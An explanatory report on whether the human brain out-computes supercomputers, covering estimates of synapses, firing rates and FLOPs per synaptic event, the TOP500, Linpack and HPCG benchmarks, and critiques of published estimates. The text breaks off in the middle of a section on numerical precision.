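# Does the human brain perform more operations per second than a supercomputer?

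## What is being compared: neurons, synapses, spikes and machine operations

Comparisons of the human brain with supercomputers usually look at how many basic steps of computation each performs in a second. Engineers measure a supercomputer's rate by timing it on a standard problem. A brain can't be timed that way, so writers estimate its rate by counting nerve cells, the connections between them and the signals that cross those connections, and then assuming how many steps of machine arithmetic each signal is worth. Writers who start from different assumptions reach opposite conclusions about which performs more.

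Two articles reached opposite conclusions about K, which Fujitsu built in Japan and which was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2011. Fischetti's *Computers versus Brains*, a short piece in Scientific American that November, said K computed four times faster than a brain and held ten times as much data, and declared, "The contraptions have won." *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*, published by TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, favored the brain. It reported that Japanese and German scientists had used nearly 83,000 of K's processors to mimic one second of activity in one percent of a human brain, and that the run took 40 minutes.

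The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Fischetti compared K's speed at arithmetic with an estimate for the brain. The simulation team measured how long K takes to imitate neurons, and found that it needs 2,400 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a hundredth of the brain. Whichever side has to imitate the other loses this kind of test, and the brain would do far worse than K. K performed about 10.5 million billion calculations per second, so a person with pencil and paper who managed one a minute would need some 20 billion years to get through a single second of K's work.

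Other versions of the two claims are just as loose. The headline of ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* uses the top end of a range. That range comes from AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, which estimated that the brain was anywhere from level with IBM's Sequoia supercomputer to thirty times ahead of it. The estimate compared how fast each system moves information internally, not how much arithmetic it does. Thomas Hartung, a Johns Hopkins scientist who hopes to build computers out of lab-grown brain tissue, made both claims in one statement to the trade magazine Lab Manager. He said that the brain is "still unmatched by modern computers" and that the American supercomputer Frontier exceeded the computational capacity of a brain in June 2022.

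### One signal, step by step

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives the following textbook description, which he regards as basically settled science. A neuron has a cell body, called the soma. Branches called dendrites receive most of the signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end into many terminals, each of which stops just short of another cell, usually at one of that cell's dendrites. This junction is called a synapse.

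A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane even when it is quiet, and its signals are changes in that voltage. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside the cell, and the difference in charge produces the voltage.

When a signal from another cell reaches a synapse on a dendrite, channels in the membrane open, ions flow through, and the local voltage shifts slightly. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards a threshold, and inhibitory ones push it away. A single push normally has little effect alone, so the pushes from many synapses have to add up. If the voltage reaches the threshold, a different set of channels opens, more ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike, or action potential.

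The spike runs down the axon to the terminals, where it opens further channels that let calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter molecules into the gap. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors on the next cell, channels open in that cell's membrane, and its voltage shifts.

The chance that a spike arriving at a synapse releases transmitter ranges from less than one in ten at some synapses to more than nine in ten at others. People who count synaptic events generally include every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether or not it releases transmitter.

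Synaptic events also have to be counted separately from spikes. A typical neuron forms between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so a single spike causes thousands of synaptic events. Two estimates of brain activity can therefore differ by that factor if one counts spikes and the other counts synaptic events, even before considering arithmetic operations. The firing rate is the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Multiplying it by the number of synapses in the brain gives the number of synaptic events per second.

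Neuroscientists usually summarise the effect of one spike at one synapse with a single number, the synaptic weight. It gives the expected size of the voltage change in the receiving cell, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of what the brain learns seems to be stored in those changes. The weight is therefore both a stored value and part of the processing. An ordinary chip separates storage from processing and has to move data between memory and processor for every calculation, as Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*.

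The usual counts omit whatever computation the dendrites do before the voltage reaches the soma, along with several other processes. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and affect whole groups of cells. Some neurons connect through electrical synapses, which pass current directly in both directions. The electric field around one cell may influence its neighbours, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may do more than maintenance.

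### What counts as an operation

The unit for machines looks firmer, but it also involves a choice. Carlsmith defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a given analysis treats as basic. Someone comparing supercomputers treats multiplying two numbers as basic, while a chip designer treats it as a long series of much simpler logic steps on ones and zeros. Counting those steps would give the same machine, running at the same speed, a far higher score.

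The standard unit of work in supercomputing is the floating point operation, or FLOP. A computer stores a floating point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as a scientist writes 370 million as 3.7 × 10^8. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses a narrower definition for its own ranking, which counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers.

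FLOPs are a quantity and FLOP/s are a rate, just as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The press often writes "FLOPS", which makes it unclear which is meant.

The numbers are too large to write out, so this report uses powers of ten, where 10^15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, so 10^14 × 10^1 = 10^15, and dividing subtracts them. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, and most estimates for the brain are meant to be no more precise than that. A megaflop is a million (10^6) FLOP/s, a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s. The fastest computer of 1964, the CDC 6600, delivered 3 megaflops, according to TechTarget's *What is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)?*. The leader in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, more than 700 billion times as much.

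In these units, K ran at 10.5 petaflops. During the 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) of the brain simulation, K could have performed at most 2,400 × 1.05 × 10^16, or about 2.5 × 10^19, floating-point operations. Fischetti's "four times faster" implies that the brain runs at between 2 and 3 petaflops.

### An artificial neuron worked by hand

Converting synaptic events to FLOPs requires a model of a neuron that a machine can run. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first mathematical one in 1943. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, by Advait Madhavan of the US standards institute NIST, explains that the cell adds up its neighbours' activity, weighted by their importance, and that its output depends on the total. Artificial neural networks still use units of this kind.

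Take a unit with three inputs, whose values are 3, 1 and 2. Each number stands for how active one neighbouring neuron is. The weights on the three connections are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 1. The first step is to multiply each input by its weight:

- 3 × 0.5 = 1.5
- 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8
- 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

The unit then adds the results to get 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.1. This is above the threshold, so the unit outputs a 1. If the second neighbour had been twice as active, its contribution would have been −1.6 and the total 0.3, so the unit would have output a 0.

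This took three multiplications, two additions and one comparison with the threshold. A unit with n inputs needs n multiplications and n − 1 additions, for a total of 2n − 1 FLOPs, or 1,999 for 1,000 inputs. The comparison happens only once per neuron, so it hardly affects the total. For any neuron with a realistic number of synapses, the total is about two FLOPs per input, one multiplication and one addition.

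People often count a synaptic event as two FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition. The multiplication represents the effect of a signal passing through a synapse of a certain strength, and the addition represents the summing of voltage changes in the receiving cell.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think that even two operations per synaptic event is generous for this simple model. A spike either arrives or does not, so the input is 1 or 0, and the machine can skip the multiplication and just add the weight to a running total when a spike arrives. If the first and third neighbours each send one spike and the second stays silent, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes two additions for two synaptic events and no work for the silent synapse. (Much existing hardware would multiply by zero anyway, which Carlsmith treats as an engineering problem.) The inputs of 3, 1 and 2 in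 the first version of the example make sense as firing rates. But a rate of 3 then stands for several spikes, perhaps three within some short window, and one multiplication and one addition cover all three.

The simple model counts a synaptic event as one or two FLOPs. The figure for real neurons may well be higher, because they turn inputs into outputs in a far more complicated way than artificial ones do, as Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* explains.

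Whatever the right figure, it measures how much computation a machine needs to model the event. Estimates of this sort do not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and has only an old steel bridge to study. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, the builder can find a number that is enough. It need not be the smallest possible number, because the builder can learn little from the steel bridge about how few bricks a design could use. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until the builder specifies what the bricks must achieve.

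The same goes for "the FLOP/s of the brain". Carlsmith separates several meanings, including the FLOP/s a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks by any method and the FLOP/s it would need to perform them in a brain-like way. K's 40-minute run is relevant to the brain-like version. Fischetti did not specify which meaning the fourfold lead referred to.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case that the brain out-computes supercomputers takes five premises:

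1. The brain produces a certain number of neural events per second, usually synaptic events. Call it R.
2. Each event is worth a certain number of operations. Call it c.
3. The machine performs a certain number of operations per second. Call it M.
4. The operations in premise 2 and the operations in premise 3 are the same unit, so that R × c and M belong on one scale.
5. A system that performs more operations per second is a better computer.

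The brain performs more operations per second than the machine if R × c is larger than M, and fewer if it is smaller. The two popular claims therefore use the same argument with different numbers. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Carlsmith quotes, calculated the brain's total by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

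Madhavan writes that the brain performs "the equivalent of an exaflop". When a reader asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan replied that the calculations were back-of-the-envelope and that published figures range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. The K computer performs about 10^16, which is ten times the lowest of those figures and a hundredth of the highest.

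The first three premises also give the break-even value, the number of FLOPs that one synaptic event must count as for the brain's total to equal the machine's. It equals M divided by R. For a brain with 10^15 synaptic events per second and a one-exaflop machine, it would be 10^18 ÷ 10^15, or 1,000 FLOPs per event.

Some writers estimate the brain's total without counting events. The engineer K. Eric Drexler compared what AI systems do on narrow tasks with what parts of the brain do, and concluded in 2019 that petaflop machines exceed "the basic functional capacity of the human brain". The passage appears in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. This method replaces premises 1 and 2 with a different estimate.

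Popular accounts seldom state premises 4 and 5. In Madhavan's sentence, the word "equivalent" implies premise 4. ScienceAlert relied on a form of premise 5 when it concluded, within one sentence, from a thirtyfold lead at shifting information that "we should be able to out-think the robots".

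## Counting the brain's signals from neurons, synapses and firing rates

The first premise needs a value for R, the number of synaptic events in the brain per second. Nearly everyone gets it from one formula:

synaptic events per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

Multiplying the total number of synapses by the average firing rate works only if neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. For example, suppose one neuron has 1,000 outgoing synapses and fires 10 times a second, while another has 9,000 and fires once a second. Together they cause 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000 synaptic events per second. The formula gives 10,000 synapses × 5.5 Hz = 55,000, almost three times the true number. Correcting for this would require firing rates and synapse counts for every type of cell in the brain, and the usual estimates don't include this correction.

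The number of neurons affects the formula only through the number of synapses, which researchers usually calculate by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron.

### Neurons

For a long time the standard figure for the number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, recounts how published estimates went from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, then settled on 100 billion around 1991 with no clear study to support it.

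The figure that replaced it comes from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*. Counting cells in thin slices works badly for a whole brain, because the brain is large and its cells are packed very unevenly. So they turned each brain into a liquid by preserving the tissue, cutting it up and grinding the pieces in detergent, which broke the cells open but left their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, stained the DNA with a fluorescent dye and counted the nuclei in a small measured volume under a microscope. They then multiplied the density of nuclei by the liquid's total volume to get the number of nuclei, which equals the number of cells if each cell has one nucleus.

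To find out what fraction of the cells were neurons, the researchers added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of glia, and checked at least 500 nuclei in each sample. Each brain typically took four to six weeks.

The average was 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and about as many other cells. The ± figure is the standard deviation across only four brains, all from men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. The count is slightly low because it leaves out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and a few types of neuron that have no NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues consider the unstained neurons too few to matter.

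The neurons are mostly not where the mass is:

| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 82% | 16.3 ± 2.2 | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 ± 6.7 | 80% |
| Rest of the brain | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% |

Four out of five of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the skull that is best known for helping to coordinate movement. But most of the abilities people have in mind when they compare brains with computers, such as language and planning, depend heavily on the cortex.

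Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, objects that four brains can't support a figure as exact as 86 billion. Goriely worked out the four counts from the published average, spread and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Their standard deviation is 8.1 billion, so the standard error of their average is 8.1 ÷ √4, or about 4 billion. With four brains, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, so the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

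A second study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two studies' intervals barely touch, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter on average, but the second-lightest of the five had the most neurons. The women were also older, but cortical neurons seem to decline very little in normal ageing.

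Lent (2025) defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Lent, who co-authored the 2009 count and whose group also ran the study of women, answered criticism of the sample size by stressing how hard it is to study human brains after death, but recommended using such estimates cautiously. Goriely seems to be right about the statistics. But the dispute hardly matters for R, since 61 and 99 billion neurons differ by a factor of 1.6 and the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

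The count for the cortex alone is less settled. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, applied the same liquefying method to 43 brains and found 10.2 ± 1.7 billion neurons in the neocortex, excluding the inner part of the temporal lobe. An earlier study sampled cells in slices under the microscope and found 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men. This difference of about a factor of two matters again for firing rates, because the best evidence on those is about the cortex.

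### Synapses

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain. Synapses are between 200 and 500 nanometres across, so seeing one requires an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death.

The common shortcut for estimating the brain's synapse count is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. With about 10^11 neurons and the textbook 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the total is 10^14 to 10^15. Starting from 86 billion neurons instead gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14, which is the same at this level of precision.

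Each synapse connects two neurons, a sender and a receiver. If the figure for synapses per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, multiplying it by the number of neurons counts every synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, which estimates how much storage a map of all human synapses would need, halves the product for this reason.

The other mistake is to treat a cell with many synapses as typical. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a figure of about 30,000 synapses for one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. If all 16 billion cortical neurons had that many, the cortex would hold 4.8 × 10^14 synapses. The same article says the human cortex has about 10^14 dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit. The two figures are hard to reconcile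 if 30,000 is an average.

The other approach is to count synapses in a small block of tissue and scale up. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found that the grey matter of the cortex weighs 485 grams on average, and a gram of brain tissue takes up about a cubic centimetre, so the volume is roughly 485,000 cubic millimetres. Multiplying this by three published densities gives:

- 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, the value that *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses for the whole cortex: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.
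- 4.1 × 10^8, the average that *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports for part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus: 2.0 × 10^14.
- 1.5 × 10^8, from a fragment of about one cubic millimetre in which Google scientists mapped 150 million connections, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*: 7 × 10^13.

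These totals leave out the cerebellum, and the densities come from small samples that may not be typical. Still, the totals are all near the bottom of the textbook range of 10^14 to 10^15, as is AI Impacts' estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. The textbook range fairly reflects what people believe, but the evidence for 2 or 3 × 10^14 looks better to me than the evidence for 10^15.

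### Firing rates

The firing rate is the hardest input to estimate. When researchers stimulated slices of human cortex, one fast-firing type of neuron reached an average of 338 times a second. In living animals, neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10.

That rate may be too high because the traditional recording method can miss quiet neurons. Experimenters push a fine electrode into the tissue and record spikes from nearby cells, so a cell that stays silent during the session is left out of the average. Suppose one of ten neurons near the electrode fires at 5 Hz and the other nine fire once every 20 seconds, or 0.05 Hz. In a short recording, the experimenter may pick up only the busy cell and report 5 Hz. The true average is (5 + 9 × 0.05) ÷ 10, or about 0.5 Hz, roughly a tenth of the reported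 rate.

The silent cells could be a large majority. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are silent. This isn't true of every region, and some cell types, including Purkinje cells, are active most of the time.

Energy gives a way round the problem. After every spike, cells have to spend energy pumping ions back across their membranes. If you know how much energy the tissue uses, you can subtract what it needs when no cell is firing and see how many spikes the rest will pay for:

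average firing rate = energy available for spikes per second ÷ (energy per spike × number of neurons)

An estimate based on energy use includes the silent neurons, since the energy figure covers the whole tissue. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for the brain's grey matter in 2001, and Peter Lennie did so for the human cortex in 2003.

Carlsmith reports that Lennie estimated an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz, or one spike about every six seconds. When Lennie chose parameters that all tended to underestimate the energy a spike uses, the average rose to 0.94 Hz. At 1.8 Hz the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 Hz it would need more than the entire body uses.

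The weak point of the estimate is the energy used per spike. If the true figure is half of Lennie's, the same energy supply could sustain twice the firing rate. The disagreement over the number of cortical neurons matters less, because half as many neurons could each fire twice as often on the same energy, and the total number of spikes would be the same.

A more serious limitation is that Lennie's budget covers only the cortex, which has a fifth of the brain's neurons. Using its result for the whole brain assumes that the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons fire about as rarely as cortical neurons. If they don't, the total for spikes could be far too high or too low. The total for synaptic events depends on how many synapses the cerebellum's neurons have. The density figures above imply that the cortex alone has roughly 10^14 synapses.

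AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence and estimated an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz.

### The total

With 86 billion neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 Hz, the brain sends between 8.6 × 10^9 and 8.6 × 10^10 spikes per second, or about 10^10 to 10^11. For synaptic events the sum is:

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 Hz = 10^13 events per second
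- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 Hz = 10^15 events per second

So R is between 10^13 and 10^15. The high end assumes both the largest synapse count and the highest firing rate, which may not be possible together. Synaptic events also use energy, so a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron has less energy available for each additional spike. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't try to work out which combinations the brain has enough energy to sustain.

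The range could also be too low. If neurons average 10 Hz, the top rises to 10^16. Lennie's estimate would then have to be too low by a factor of ten even with the parameters that assume each spike uses little energy, and by a factor of about sixty with the parameters Lennie preferred.

AI Impacts estimates that 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals cross connections in the brain per second, which is well inside the range. The low end is 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 Hz, and the high end is 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 Hz. This is the same formula with a narrower range for synapses and a slightly wider one for firing rates, so the estimate isn't independent support.

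### Earlier estimates

People have been doing this multiplication for decades, and their results differ by a factor of 100,000. Carlsmith collected many of these estimates. The table below shows seven, by the mathematician John von Neumann, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark. The last two columns convert the estimates to the same unit, first using the firing rate each author assumed and then using 0.1 to 1 Hz.

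| Estimate | Inputs | Stated total per second | Synaptic events per second | Same synapses at 0.1 to 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann 1958 | 10^10 neurons × 14 impressions per second | about 10^11 bits | does not count synapses | |
| Merkle 1989 | 10^15 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 synapse operations | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Mead 1990 | 10^16 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 "complex operations" | 10^17 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
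| Freitas 1996 | 10^10 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOPs | 10^14 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Bostrom 1998 | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 Hz × 5 bits | 10^17 operations | 5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10^14 synapses × 200 Hz | 2 × 10^16 calculations | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10^11 neurons × 10,000 synapses × 1 Hz | 10^15 FLOPs | 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

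Mead's figures are inconsistent, because ten impulses per second at each of 10^16 synapses make 10^17 events per second, ten times the stated total. The synapse count should most likely have been 10^15, which would give the stated total and match Merkle's inputs exactly. A count of 10^16 would also give each of 10^11 neurons an average of 100,000 synapses, ten times the top of the textbook range.

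Von Neumann's figure is the lowest because it treats each neuron as a single receiver of signals. The other estimates range from 10^12 to 10^17. Carlsmith attributes the variation in estimates of this type mainly to different synapse counts and firing rates. That is right for most of them, but the lowest and highest of these, by Freitas and Bostrom, also use different units. Freitas divides 10^14 bits per second by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time worked on 64-bit numbers, while Bostrom counts each signal as five bits. These choices make Bostrom's estimate 5 × 64 = 320 times larger than Freitas's. His fiftyfold larger synapse count and tenfold higher firing rate make it larger by another factor of 500.

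With Mead's error corrected, the six estimates that count synapses range from 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 in the common unit. They differ only because they use different assumed firing rates (1 to 200 Hz) and synapse counts (10^13 to 10^15).

Replacing the firing rates with 0.1 to 1 Hz brings every estimate except Freitas's inside the range for R. Freitas's estimate is low because it assumes 10^10 neurons, about a ninth of the modern count, and gives them the minimum number of synapses. The agreement among the others is weak evidence that they are right, because they all use the same method and would share any error in it.

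Merkle also made an estimate from the energy it takes to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along the way. This gave about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, a fifth of the total from guessing a rate of 10 Hz.

Higher totals are still in use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support, assumes that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, with 10^16 as the central value. Sharma says that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end of this range. But 10^15 is the top of the range for R, the most that synapse counts and energy budgets allow for such events at one operation each.

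### Every neuron at full speed

Some of the high firing rates come from treating a neuron's maximum rate as its average. In 2005 Kurzweil attributed the rate of 200 per second to a "reset time" of five milliseconds. A cell that needs five milliseconds to recover can fire at most 200 times a second, but its average rate may be lower.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the brain's computing speed at 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops, which would put it in the same class as the fastest supercomputers. They multiply the number of neurons by the firing rate and the number of FLOPs that one spike is worth.

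For the number of neurons they use 86 billion. They value a spike at 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs, on the reasoning that a neuron adds up one number from each of its synapses before it fires. The firing rate is one divided by the absolute refractory period, the brief time after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire again whatever its input. They take this to be between half a millisecond and one millisecond, which allows 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The sums are then:

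- Low end: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 10^3 FLOPs × 1,000 Hz = 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 86 petaflops
- High end: 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 10^4 FLOPs × 2,000 Hz = 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1.72 exaflops

Now keep everything else and put in the average rate:

- Low end: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^3 × 0.1 Hz = 8.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s
- High end: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10^4 × 1 Hz = 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

The low end falls by a factor of 10,000, and the high end falls by a factor of 2,000, from 1.72 exaflops to less than one petaflop. The new range is almost exactly the range for R, as expected, because one addition per synapse is the simplest way to count the operations in a synaptic event. The earlier estimate reached supercomputer scale because of its firing rate, not its neuron or synapse counts.

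Ma and Guo call their figure a maximum, and it isn't wrong as an upper limit, but no brain could run anywhere near it. Lennie estimates that a cortex averaging 1.8 Hz would already use more energy than the whole brain normally gets, and 1,000 Hz is more than 500 times that rate. Ma and Guo cite the same paper for how much power the brain uses for computing and communication, so firing at their rate would take more power than the figure they rely on allows.

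The neurons in their own simulations also fired more slowly. They modelled groups of ten neurons with different wiring. The fastest group, in which every neuron connected to every other, fired at about 340 Hz. Two other groups averaged 76 and 167 Hz, and a sparsely connected one stopped firing after a few spikes.

They also offer a second and higher estimate, 6.24 exaflops, which is the one in their abstract. It is the only one of their figures that beats the fastest machine in their comparison, the American supercomputer El Capitan, which they list at 2.75 exaflops. This estimate doesn't count spikes. It starts from the amount of information the brain could store, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, and assumes that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds. Each FLOP uses up three 64-bit numbers, two for the inputs and one for the result:

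7.48 × 10^18 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This calculation goes wrong in the storage figure. Ma and Guo assume that the timing of a neuron's activity can carry information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which they describe as the physical limit of time. A spike lasts around a millisecond, some 10^40 times longer. They acknowledge that the real limit for neurons is unknown and suggest that it might lie between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds), but they used the Planck time to calculate the 6.24 exaflops.

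## What a supercomputer's operations per second measure

The third premise needs a value for M, the number of operations the machine performs per second. Engineers can time a computer, but it performs far more operations per second on some problems than on others, and more still when it works with shorter numbers. On three standard tests, the fastest supercomputer of late 2026 scored 0.022, 2.198 and 7.92 exaflops.

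### The Linpack test

Quoted supercomputer speeds nearly always come from the TOP500 ranking. It began in 1993 as a one-off list for a conference in Mannheim, Germany, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The organisers made a second list later that year, found the comparison useful, and have published a new one every June and November since.

A machine's rank depends on a single test, High Performance Linpack, in which it solves a large system of linear equations. A system of two equations is enough to see the work involved:

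- 2x + y = 8
- 4x + 5y = 22

The first step is to divide 4 by 2, which gives the number of times to subtract the first equation from the second. Then 5 − 2 × 1 = 3 and 22 − 2 × 8 = 6, which leaves 3y = 6, so y = 2. Putting that back into the first equation gives x = (8 − 1 × 2) ÷ 2 = 3. The whole job took three multiplications, three subtractions and three divisions, or nine FLOPs. (TOP500's definition of a FLOP leaves out division, but a large system needs so few divisions compared with everything else that this hardly matters.)

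Linpack's equations are dense, which means practically every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n of them takes about ⅔ × n³ FLOPs, so doubling the number of unknowns requires eight times as many. A system with 10 million unknowns needs about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOPs. The score is the number of FLOPs divided by the time in seconds, so a machine that solved this system in five minutes would score about 2.2 exaflops.

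### Theoretical peak and measured speed

Manufacturers also quote a theoretical peak, which requires no measurement. It is the speed the machine would reach if every part of every chip did useful arithmetic on every clock cycle.

LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that leads the list, has 13,789,440 processor cores, which are the units on a chip that carry out instructions. Each chip has 304 of them, so there are 45,360 chips. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, gives the rated speed of one chip as 60.3 teraflops (6.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic. The clock ticks 1.55 billion times a second, so this rating assumes that each core performs 128 FLOPs per tick. The peak for the whole machine is then:

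45,360 chips × 6.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s

TOP500 lists the machine's peak as 2.736 exaflops and its measured Linpack speed as 2.198 exaflops, which is 80% of the peak. The machine loses the other 20% to delays such as moving numbers between chips and waiting for one step to finish before the next can start.

Comparisons with the brain sometimes mix up a supercomputer's theoretical peak and its measured speed. Ma and Guo list El Capitan at 2.75 exaflops, which is its theoretical peak, but its measured speed is 1.809 exaflops.

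### The November 2026 list

TOP500 (2026) announced its latest list on 16 November. The top ten machines were the same as in June, and five machines reached an exaflop:

| Rank | Machine | Country | Linpack speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 |
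| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 |

The 500 machines on the Top500 list reached a combined 19.57 exaflops, and the slowest reached 2.857 petaflops, according to a Russian report, Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). K, the world's fastest in 2011 at 10.5 petaflops, would still make the list. The slowest machine runs at about the speed Fischetti gave the brain, between 2 and 3 petaflops. If his figure is right, hundreds of existing supercomputers perform more operations per second than a brain.

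### Fewer calculations per number

Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well. A system with 10 million unknowns has 10^14 coefficients (the numbers in front of the unknowns), and solving it takes 6.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, an average of millions of operations per coefficient. A chip can therefore keep calculating for a long time with each block of numbers it fetches from memory.

In many scientific problems, though, most of the coefficients in the equations are zero. In a simulation of heat spreading through a solid, for example, the temperature at each point depends directly only on the points next to it, so each equation contains only a handful of unknowns. TOP500 also ranks machines on a problem of this type, using a test called High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG). The machine starts from a guess and improves it over many passes through the equations. In the main step of each pass, it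 fetches a coefficient, does one multiplication and one addition with it, then fetches the next. The processors are idle for most of the test because memory can't supply numbers fast enough.

LineShine leads this ranking too, but with 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed. The order below it differs from Linpack's. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on Linpack with 442 petaflops, but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with 16 petaflops. Frontier, three times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, is fourth with 14 petaflops.

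A simulation of neurons probably resembles HPCG more than Linpack. Each spike goes to thousands of synapses, and the machine has to look up the weight of each one just to add it to a total.

K's 40-minute run shows how large the gap can be. One percent of a brain produces between 10^11 and 10^13 synaptic events per second. At two FLOPs per event, one second of activity takes at most 2 × 10^13 FLOPs, which K could do in about two milliseconds at its Linpack speed. The run took 2,400 seconds, more than a million times as long. Some of the difference comes from extra arithmetic, since even a simple simulation has to keep updating each cell's voltage between spikes. But the simulated neurons were simple, and arithmetic alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of a million.

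### Shorter numbers

A computer can also go faster than its Linpack speed if it uses less precise numbers. Precision here means how many bits (ones and zeros) the machine uses to store each number. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Here is π in four common formats:

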